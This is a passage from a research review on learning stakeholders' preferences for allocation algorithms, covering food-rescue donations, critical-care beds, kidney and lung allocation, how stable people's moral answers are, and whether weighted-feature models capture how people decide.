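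Each participant first spent an hour on 40 to 50 comparisons, thinking aloud. Each comparison described two organisations by features such as travel time, number of clients, poverty in the clients' neighbourhood and weeks since the last donation. Thirteen of the participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions. The program fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each participant's answers. With about eight features, it had far more information per weight than the 14 answers of a typical Moral Machine player provide.

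Participants could also write a scoring rule of their own. The researchers then showed them this rule and the learned model as graphs, without revealing which was which, and asked which one represented them better. Ten of the 15 who got this far chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. Half of the 14 learned models tested were right at least 90% of the time, but the worst was right only 56% of the time, slightly better than chance.

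People did not always choose the model that best predicted their answers. The director of a shelter chose his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He distrusted his answers to the pairwise comparisons and thought that a policy should start from principles. One of the charity's employees found that the comparisons made her think of everyday problems such as travel time, whereas the rule she had written favoured poor neighbourhoods. She chose the learned model because she found it more realistic. A study that used only pairwise comparisons would not have recorded the policy in her written rule.

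When a donation comes in, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Kahng and colleagues proved their results about prediction errors with this kind of system in mind. The votes are weighted by role, because all but one of the participants thought a person's influence should depend on it. Averaging the participants' proposals gave the charity's staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each employee holds about 15% of the vote and each donor less than 2%. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out before they could compare and approve their models, but their models' rankings still count.

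The program shows the dispatcher the top twelve organisations and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the decision. Nearly all the participants wanted this arrangement. One employee pointed out that a computer will never have information such as which recipient loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had handled in 2018.

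| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Spreading donations out is easy, since even picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. The voting models also favored poorer areas without making drives longer. But the test favored the program over the dispatchers. Although it excluded recipients that were closed or did not take the type of food, it otherwise assumed that recipients accepted every delivery and that a volunteer was always available.

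All the participants said that involving several groups made the program fairer and increased their trust in it. Some employees also learned about their colleagues and volunteers. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but several volunteers' models showed otherwise. One volunteer thought the program was fair but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. All these participants had helped to build the system. The researchers did not ask outsiders, such as the many organisations that had no model in the vote, whether they found it fair.

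In 2019 the researchers planned to put the program into use. 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers now use a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, it grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the earlier study. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, and ranks the rest higher if they are nearby or have gone a long time without a donation. The description does not mention individual models or votes.

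The new tool also leaves out local food insecurity, because the data are patchy across the cities that use the software. In 2019, the charity's staff gave the most weight to travel time and time since the last donation, whereas the other groups gave poverty and access to food about as much weight as those two factors. So the ranking now in use looks more like the staff's models than the combined vote.

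Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that organisations in the bottom quarter for deliveries have doubled their number of deliveries since the tool was introduced. Some would probably have caught up anyway, since organisations selected for unusually low numbers tend to move back towards the average. The charity's newer AI projects deal with other tasks. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language-model tool that has sorted volunteer feedback there since May 2025, and *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* is about finding drivers.

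### Hospital beds in the pandemic

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare whole policies instead of individual patients. They simulated 25 policies for allocating critical-care beds in the United Kingdom between April and July 2020. Each policy scored patients by age and days of waiting and gave free beds to those with the highest scores. Respondents saw how many life-years each policy would save, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. Comparing policies lets people say how a rule should treat groups, which they cannot do by choosing between two patients.

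The study's main purpose was to test a way of choosing the questions. The program keeps track of every set of weights that fits a person's answers so far, with some allowance for mistakes. It rates each policy by the lowest score that any of those weights would give it, and it recommends the policy with the best guarantee:

recommended policy = the x that maximises (the minimum of u·x over all weights u that are still possible)

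For each question it could ask, it works out what this guarantee would be after each possible answer and keeps the worst result. It then asks the question with the best worst-case guarantee.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, lives saved and equal access, each scored from 0 to 1, and a person's weights on them add up to 1. Policy S scores 0.9 on lives saved and 0.4 on equal access, policy T scores 0.4 and 0.9, and policy R scores 0.6 on both. Before any questions, R is the safe choice because it guarantees 0.6 whatever the weights are, while S and T guarantee only 0.4. Asking the person to choose between S and R might not help. If she prefers S, her weight on lives saved is at least 0.4, so S guarantees 0.6, the same as R. Asking her to choose between S and T is better, because whichever policy she prefers then guarantees 0.65. The program therefore asks about S and T, and it can make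 a good recommendation without learning her exact weights.

Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 Mechanical Turk workers and kept 193 after removing careless or repeated responses. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the program and ten random ones, with puzzles in between. Half started with the random questions. The program recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and in the last question the person chose between the two policies.

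About 20% of the respondents were indifferent or had received the same recommendation twice. Of the remaining 155, 94 preferred the policy based on the chosen questions, and 61, or about two in five, preferred the one based on random questions. The study reports this as an improvement of 21%, which is the 33-person gap divided by 155. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

The respondents also worked quickly, averaging 6.5 minutes for the whole questionnaire, or less than 19 seconds per comparison, even though each comparison involved two policies with 14 outcomes each. About half said that they worked in healthcare, but the study gives no separate results for them. Each respondent received their own recommendation, and the researchers did not combine the answers into a policy for a hospital. They suggest treating a recommended policy as a starting point for further work.

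### The US transplant network asks its members

The closest official counterpart to these studies is an exercise on kidneys from deceased donors, run by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States. The network was planning to replace its fixed categories of patients with a single points score, a system it calls continuous distribution, which meant deciding how many points each consideration should carry. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports the answers of 431 people who took part early that year.

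Participants compared eight considerations two at a time, each described as a kind of patient. They rated how much more important one was than the other on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9, which measured strength of preference directly. Medical urgency, described as a patient who can no longer have dialysis, ranked first, and living very near the donor's hospital ranked last. One participant warned in a comment that hospitals might game a rule that rewards urgency.

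Of the participants, 65% worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients or their relatives and 1% belonged to the general public or other groups. If everyone counts equally, the result mostly reflects the views of hospital staff. Larkin also gives a version that weights six groups equally, but this gives the handful of people in the last group a sixth of the influence. Neither version was binding, and the report reminds the network's kidney committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and asks it to consider the comments and its own priorities too.

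The committee has since gained a different tool, a website for exploring simulated allocation policies. Like the respondents in the pandemic study, members could use it to judge policies by their outcomes. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes the program behind it, which simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. The team simulated 50,000 policies and highlighted four that balance the goals differently. But in 2025, according to *A Year in Review* (2026) by the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, the agency ordered a pause in related work on continuous distribution. It first wanted to deal with organs that had gone to patients out of the official order.

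### Crowds, stakeholders and checks on the result

| | Who answered | What their answers could decide | How the designers checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues | 289 online workers | Ties between equally large sets of transplants | Simulated kidney exchange |
| Lee and colleagues | 23 people involved in the service | The order of a list from which a dispatcher chooses | Rerun of 1,760 past donations, and interviews |
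| Johnston and colleagues | 193 online workers | A policy recommendation for each respondent | Respondents' choice between two recommendations |
| Larkin | 431 people, mostly transplant professionals | Advice to a committee | Committee review and public comments |

Online workers are cheap to hire and have little reason to lie, since the result will not affect them. But they may know little about the subject, and they have no particular claim to decide who gets a kidney. Stakeholders know more and have to live with the outcome, though Freedman and colleagues observe that medical training is not much help in judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

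Inviting stakeholders also does not ensure that the people most affected take part. Patients were a small minority in the transplant exercise, and the people who eat the donated food were absent from the vote in Pittsburgh. Volunteering there required a car and free time, and all but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues acknowledged these gaps and planned to recruit more widely.

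Stakeholders might answer dishonestly to favour themselves. Lee and colleagues think it virtually impossible to gain this way, because each person's model affects many decisions that nobody can predict. But an employee of a large food pantry could give extra weight to large organisations, and her model would then help her pantry a little with every donation, without her having to predict any of them. There is no sign that anyone did this, and with about 3% of the vote she could not have achieved much.

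The designers all restricted the votes' influence, so a mistake in the models could do only limited harm. A dispatcher can ignore a bad suggestion. Nobody reviews the kidney software's tie-breaks case by case, but they can never reduce the number of transplants in a round of matching. Because of these restrictions, the projects provide little evidence about what would happen if a vote determined the final decision.

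Most of the checks were simulations, which can only reveal problems that their designers thought to include. Lung allocation has gone further. According to slides from OptumHealth Education (2022), a review of the old lung policy found that distance from the donor carried 81% of the weight, and the network then used pairwise comparisons to help design a new score. In a conference abstract about these exercises, James Alcorn reported that hundreds of people took part in an earlier one and that, in initial modelling, the new policies cut deaths on the waiting list by more than a third.

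The lung score has been in use since 2023. After that, more lungs went to patients out of the official order, according to HRSA. The network accepted public comments on changes to the policy until July 3, 2026, and HRSA says its board made emergency changes to the score that year. Patient groups disagreed with the direction of policy in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026). They argued that the problem had largely resolved itself and objected that someone appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of the network's own lung committee.

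## Whether people give the same answer twice

A system built on people's votes may use their answers for years, so it matters whether they would give the same answers a week later. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with kidney comparisons, including the choice between patients A and B that split respondents 63% to 37%.

They ran two studies, recruiting 30 and 82 people through the website Prolific. Participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. The same six comparisons appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the six and opinions to differ on the other three. The software swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of their features to make repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and 52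 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability, how often a person gives their more common answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks patient A 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 80%, and the lowest possible value is 50%. Stability averaged at least 99% on the uncontroversial comparisons. On the three controversial comparisons in the second study, it averaged 86% to 88%. In their summary, the researchers put the rate of changed answers on controversial comparisons at about 10–18%, although the averages in their tables range from 10% to 14%.

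Twenty participants always made the same choice between A and B, while a few split their choices almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 were consistent on all six comparisons. Two answers from the same person also conflict more often than the averages suggest. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, two of her answers will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with more people. Of the 1,410 who began, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions. Only 132 completed all five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, and six comparisons appeared twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Those who kept coming back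 may have been more careful than those who quit, so the rate for everyone who began could be higher.

Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would differ from her usual answer only about 34% to 38% of the time with this many repeats, because whichever answer came up more often would count as her usual one. The 20% rate on the least stable comparison is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing.

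People also change their answers to moral dilemmas that don't involve kidney allocation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% moved from one side of the scale to the other, although 46% of participants didn't switch sides on any of the six.

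All these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. There is little evidence that experts are more consistent. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts rescored a set of proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been tiny.

### Close calls change most

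Haste doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, answers that took at least nine seconds were about as stable as answers overall (92% against 93%). On the controversial comparisons, people took a median of eight seconds when they departed from their usual choice and six when they didn't. A pop-up window also asked them to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so accidental clicks can't explain many of the changes.

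The amount of information in a comparison doesn't explain well why people changed their answers. Answers to one uncontroversial comparison were 99% stable, even though the patients differed in all five features.

The best predictor of whether a person's answer changed was how similarly that person valued the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On controversial comparisons, people with a smaller gap gave less stable answers (a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap and stability). Keswani and colleagues found the same relationship in their larger sample. They estimated each person's weights from comparisons shown only once, so changed answers could not have shrunk the gap. They also found that people whose choices depended on many features gave less stable answers.

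A random utility model predicts this pattern, because its noise can reverse a small gap in utility. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.8 gives a person an 86% chance of making her usual choice, which is about as stable as the answers Boerstler and colleagues observed. Changed answers are therefore compatible with the standard model, as long as the weights behind them do not change.

They still cause a practical problem, because close calls are also the most informative questions. If someone prefers a patient who would gain 20 years to an otherwise identical patient who would gain 5, a researcher learns only that she values years of life. To find out how many years she would trade for one dependent, the researcher has to ask her to choose between patients she finds almost equally deserving.

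Researchers who collect ratings of chatbots face the same trade-off. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of replies and chose again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of the comparisons where they had first called their choice "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences, which makes the test data more reliable but leaves out the close calls.

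### Whether the weights change too

Six repeated comparisons use only a small part of each session. To use the rest, both kidney teams fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and checked whether the models agreed on new comparisons. Keswani and colleagues call their measure model stability:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the models from two sessions pick the same patient in 80% of 10,000 random comparisons. If each model picks the left-hand patient half the time, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, so model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

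In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people.

Some of this disagreement comes from the fitting, since 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. To estimate how much, Boerstler and colleagues invented a respondent who always gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of dependents, and then goes through the other features in a fixed order. Models fitted to this respondent's sessions agreed on 89% of comparisons. The researchers infer from the gap between this figure and the 80% for real people that real people change how they decide from one session to the next.

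That inference goes a little too far, because the invented respondent always picks the higher-scoring patient. A real person with fixed weights who sometimes picks the lower-scoring one would also produce session models that agree less than 89% of the time. Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change, because agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew. Random wavering would produce the same disagreement after two days as after eight. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the average drift over these short periods was small.

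Some people drifted more than others. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| | Session models agreed more | Session models agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated answers more stable** | 147 people, who relied on few features from the start and on even fewer later | 49 people, who began with more features and then narrowed them down |
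| **Repeated answers less stable** | 55 people, who used many features throughout | 153 people, who used the most features and kept changing how much each one counted |

A split at the median makes about half the sample "unstable" by definition, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. They do show that the two kinds of instability usually occur in the same people. Some of this overlap is expected, because inconsistent answers also make the fitted weights less reliable.

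### What this does to a trained model

A model trained on one person's answers predicts that person less accurately when the answers are unstable. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate Bradley-Terry neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 0.16 higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable, or 16 extra mistakes per 100 predictions. They also trained a single language model, GPT-2, on everyone's pooled answers. Its error rate differed by only 0.05 between the same two groups, but it made more mistakes than the personal models in all four stability groups.

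Part of the difference was unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, even a program that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time. These mistakes may be harmless, because the program still makes the choice she makes most often.

A model that gets less accurate over time is a greater concern. The researchers trained each person's network on one session and tested it on the later ones. In the least stable group, networks trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors as the number of questions since training increased. For networks trained on the second session, the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The other groups showed smaller increases. If a hospital surveyed its staff only once, the weights for some of them would start to become outdated within days.

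Including stability in the model has not made predictions much more accurate so far. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) used two data sets from a kidney survey at Duke University and added a measure of participants' consistency to a model of everyone's pooled answers. With one algorithm, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 91.7% on the first data set and hardly changed on the second. With another algorithm, accuracy on the second data set fell from 87.0% to 86.3%.

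### When noise cancels out

Defenders of large surveys can reply that individual wavering doesn't matter because it averages out. Noothigattu and colleagues relied on this when they averaged the weights of 1.3 million people. Whether they were right to do so depends on the kind of wavering.

Suppose a share s of respondents favours option A when they think clearly and the rest favour B. A's supporters give the wrong answer with probability e_A, and B's supporters do so with probability e_B. Then

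share of answers for A = s(1 − e_A) + (1 − s)e_B

Three invented electorates show what can happen:

| True support for A | Errors by A's supporters | Errors by B's supporters | Share of answers for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |
| 55% | 14% | 14% | 53.6% |
| 55% | 20% | 6% | 46.7% |

When both sides make errors equally often, A's lead shrinks but never disappears, so a large enough survey will produce the right winner. The defenders have this case in mind. In the last row, people still make mistakes independently of one another, but A's supporters make more of them, so B wins even in a very large survey.

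The third case is plausible. People who weigh many features give inconsistent answers more often than people who rely on one or two. If those who weigh many features mostly favour A and the others mostly favour B, a survey will underestimate support for A.

In one comparison by Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9% of answers favoured the first patient, and the average stability was 86%. They doubt that the first patient was the more popular choice. But if people on both sides changed their answers equally often, this would have made the lead look smaller than it was, and true support would be about 54%. The small sample is a bigger reason for doubt, because with only 52 people the figure could easily be off by five points or more.

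Averaging also fails when something pushes many people in the same direction. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in people's existing ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various requests. Some pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words.

| Request, in two wordings | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
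|---|---|---|---|
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on both requests. For the app, their changes cancelled out, so the two averages almost matched. For the reactor, the changes were mostly in the same direction, and the average moved by 15 points. Some raters may have seen a difference between the two reactor requests that Ghafouri and colleagues did not. Even so, researchers can't judge whether an average is reliable from how often individuals contradict themselves.

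When people are asked can have a similar effect. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, participants judged trolley-style dilemmas in two sessions. In the second, they answered faster and, on average, found it less acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. Asking more people in the first session would not have revealed this change.

Tiredness could distort a kidney survey too. Suppose everybody gives 0.10 points for each year of life gained and 0.30 for each dependent. If one patient would gain five more years than another but has two fewer dependents, everybody prefers the second patient by 0.6 points to 0.5. If tired respondents look only at years of life, they will all choose the first patient, and surveying more of them won't correct the error. In practice, tired people would probably focus on different features, each choosing the one they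 care about most, and the average would still reflect those features. But a feature that many people consider and few put first, perhaps the hours a patient could work, would barely affect the result.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters who were more inconsistent than the median scored requests as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the other raters did. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. They conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise.

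The limits of the scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 is unlikely to give very different ratings the second time. Removing inconsistent raters may also not be a good remedy, because if they tend to be more permissive, it changes who gets a vote as well as how reliable the votes are.

### Error, learning, or no settled view

How a program should treat a changed answer depends on why it changed. If the new answer was a mistake, the program should ignore it. If the person reconsidered, the program should replace the old answer with the new one. The person may also have had no settled preference and formed one when asked, a possibility psychologists have studied for decades.

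Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people who changed their judgements had reasons for doing so. Someone who has been persuaded should keep the new view, so the researchers questioned 241 of their participants a third time. People who had reversed a judgement between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change their answer in the third (an odds ratio of about 4.9). Only 16% of participants reported changing their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse a judgement. None of this is conclusive, because people often misjudge why they changed their minds. Still, it suggests that reconsidering a dilemma causes only a minority of changes over a week or two.

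In the larger kidney study, it is harder to tell learning from fatigue. The 196 people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and paid attention only to what mattered most to them, in which case their early answers are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what they thought, which would favour the late answers. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

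Some participants whose answers were less stable may not have formed a view yet, while others may deliberately judge each case on its own merits. The first group needs to answer more questions before a program can learn much from them. The researchers suggest that a program could use the second group's current preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them.

A less troubling explanation for changed answers is indifference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing her mind. But the choice still matters to the patients, and a program trained on one session could turn a casual choice into a firm rule that always favours the same kind of patient. The researchers therefore want models that can recognise indifference.

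Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether some answers record any preference at all. Their paper is about the ratings that companies use to train language models, but the argument applies to any survey. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, a person may choose differently depending on whether a doctor mentions a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

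Ghafouri and colleagues searched a data set of chatbot ratings for people who had scored exactly the same reply more than once, at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and concluded that in 25 the rater had no real preference. One person, for example, gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified another 14 cases as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion about the task and only one to a real but unsettled view.

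This is weak evidence for a claim about moral preferences. The researchers selected 44 cases in which the scores conflicted, so the sample can't show how often people lack a view. They sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the reply, and they admit that others might sort them differently. They put all 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk in the "no preference" group, largely because small talk seemed to offer nothing to have a preference about. Only four cases concerned contested values, and they classified three of those as constructed preferences and none as an absence of preference.

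A constructed preference can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses patient A in three out of four settings, a program may reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But a random utility model cannot distinguish this person from someone who has no view or someone who reacts to the wording, because all three can choose A 75% of the time. To tell them apart, a researcher has to repeat some questions unchanged and others in different words.

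### Choosing questions from unstable answers

Unstable answers are a particular problem for active learning, in which a program chooses each new question based on the person's earlier answers. If those answers no longer reflect what the person thinks, the program will also choose its later questions badly.

In 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One picks the comparison that is closest to a tie under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks the sets of weights that could explain the answers so far and picks the comparison whose answer should give the most information about which set is right. The simulated respondents answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers then checked how well the fitted weights predicted the respondents' choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

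While respondents' preferences stayed the same, both active methods did better than random questions. The researchers then made those preferences change partway through the survey. In one version, respondents began to consider only the feature they cared about most. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questions again within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the survey. Their early questions had covered details of a preference the respondent no longer held, a problem random questions avoid because they don't depend on earlier answers.

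The benefit of active learning also depended on the source of the noise. In one set of simulations, respondents had fixed weights and the noise came in only when they compared the two scores. There, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questions after as few as 20 comparisons. In another set, the weights themselves varied from question to question around a central value, and active learning had almost no advantage. The 55 people in the kidney study whose answers wavered while their models stayed similar look more like the first kind of respondent. The 153 who kept changing how much each feature counted look more like the second, and selecting questions carefully may gain nothing for them.

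These were simulated people with simple preferences, and no study has yet compared the two approaches on respondents after measuring how stable their answers were. Johnston and colleagues compared selected and random questions on real people, but their program modeled each person with one fixed set of weights.

Keswani and colleagues suggest that a program could ignore the first few answers or give more weight to recent ones. Either approach would help if a respondent worked out her view during the survey, but if she grew tired, it would discount her most careful answers.

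## Whether weighted features describe how people decide

Even someone who always gives the same answers may not reach them by weighing features and adding up the results, which is how a preference vector represents decisions. To learn how people decide, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public online in the first half of 2024. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys.

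### Twenty people think aloud

The interviewer first asked which facts about a patient should and should not matter. Participants then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained their reasoning as they went. In the first choice, the patients differed only in two features that the participant had just called relevant, and each feature favoured a different patient. The other two choices were the same for everyone. They came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where respondents had often changed their answers to these two choices. In one of them, between patients A and B, 14 of the 20 participants picked A.

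People who agreed that a feature mattered often disagreed about why. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how much the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others as earning an earlier place in the queue. Some cared about past drinking because it might predict how well the patient would look after a new kidney, while others thought patients should be held responsible for damaging the old one. These two groups might disagree about a patient who had stopped drinking, even if their survey answers showed the same weight for past drinking.

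Participants also ignored much of the information they saw. Most disregarded the hours a patient could work. Seven ignored features on which the two patients differed only slightly. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. In all, half of the participants used a threshold or similarly transformed a feature. When the choice was still difficult, eight people decided by a single feature and four gave each patient points.

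Four participants changed their minds about a feature while talking. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to count them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, in some cases because they wanted to know more about the patients.

The interviewer also described five ways of deciding: going with your gut, minimising regret, seeking satisfaction, following if-then rules, and weighing features. Most participants said weighing features fitted them best, although they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more. These descriptions of themselves therefore support the standard model better than the reasoning they had just given aloud does. Keswani and colleagues trusted the reasoning more, because many participants seemed to confuse how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

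Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a lot of human oversight. One participant liked the idea that a computer could "do the cold math" and spare people the guilt. Another worried that a machine would not share their way of thinking and so might rank priorities differently.

### What a weighted sum cannot represent

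Suppose that someone gives a patient one point for each decade of life gained and 1.5 points for having any dependents, however many. This is a threshold rule like the one that three of the interviewees described. It settles two comparisons as follows:

| | Decades gained | Dependents | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First comparison:** patient P (chosen) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Patient Q | 2 | 0 | 2 |
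| **Second comparison:** patient R | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Patient S (chosen) | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |

No weights on decades and dependents can reproduce both choices. Each comparison sets one extra dependent against one extra decade. A weighted sum yields P only if a dependent has more weight than a decade, and yields S only if a dependent has less.

A designer can solve this by replacing the number of dependents with a feature that is 1 if the patient has any and 0 otherwise. But the designer has to know the threshold beforehand, and another respondent may have a different threshold or none.

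Features that matter only in combination cause a similar problem. Two interviewees said that dependents count only if they are young, or if the patient is young enough that the dependents are likely to be young too. In a weighted sum, a dependent adds the same amount whoever the patient is. The designer can add a feature for each combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight features form 28 pairs, and Agrawal and colleagues counted more than 11,000 three-way combinations in the Moral Machine data.

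A weighted sum can imitate a veto if the other features have a limited range. For example, a voter might never choose a patient with a violent conviction over one without. If all the other features together can make a difference of at most 10 points, a penalty of 11 points for the conviction has the same effect. But if a program averages the voters' weights, this penalty could outweigh the milder views of several other people.

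Rules that ignore small differences are harder to repair. One interviewee put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a gap of less than five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 16 | 1 |
| Z | 12 | 2 |

The rule picks Y over X and Z over Y because the years in each pair are close, so it chooses based on dependents. But it picks X over Z because their years differ by eight. No method that gives each patient a fixed score can reproduce this cycle, however complicated the formula. Nobody has shown that the interviewees' choices form such cycles, and each interviewee made only three comparisons, which is too few to find out.

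Missing information can also make fixed weights look unstable. If a survey shows only the number of dependents, a respondent may imagine toddlers in one session and teenagers in the next. Her weight for dependents will then appear to change even though her view has not, and researchers can't distinguish this from a real change in her view using the survey alone.

### How much accuracy richer models gain

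If people use thresholds and combinations, models that allow for them should predict choices better. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a two-stage model. In the first stage, the program learns a curve for each feature that converts its value into points. The curve can level off or jump at a threshold, and it can depend on the value of one other feature. In the second stage, the program adds up each patient's points and compares the totals. An ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

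They fitted the models separately to each of 55 people from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, with more than 300 answers per person on average, and tested the models on answers not used for fitting. They also invented five respondents who followed rules like those in the interviews.

| Model | First study | Second study | Invented respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
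| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than a weighted sum, much less than the typical difference in accuracy between participants. The trees and the neural network did worse than the weighted sum. They can represent thresholds and combinations, but a few hundred answers may be too few to learn them reliably.

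These results do not show that people add up weighted features, because a weighted sum can produce nearly the same choices as other rules. For example, if patients can gain one, two or three decades and have up to two dependents, the threshold rule from the first example picks a winner in 33 of the possible pairs. A weighted sum with 1 point per decade and 0.9 per dependent picks the same winner in 31 of them. In the other two, it picks a patient with no dependents who would gain one more decade over a patient with one dependent. So even when a weighted sum is 94% accurate, all its errors may affect the same kind of patient. Real respondents also sometimes contradict themselves, which makes a gap of a few percentage points hard to detect.

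The two-stage model was more useful for describing individuals. For one participant, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for the weighted sum and 70% for the decision tree. Its curves suggested that this person cared much more about the first dependent than the second, and considered years of life only when a patient had no dependents. The weighted sum showed neither pattern. The researchers have not yet tested whether people recognise themselves in such curves.

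The two-stage model beat the weighted sum and the neural network for four of the five invented respondents. The exception was a respondent who counted how many features favoured each patient. Under this rule, a patient's count depends on the other patient in the pair, and like the rule about close years, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The two-stage model can't produce such cycles because it gives each patient a score. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices sometimes form cycles, and leave open whether a machine should copy how people actually decide or an idealised version of it.

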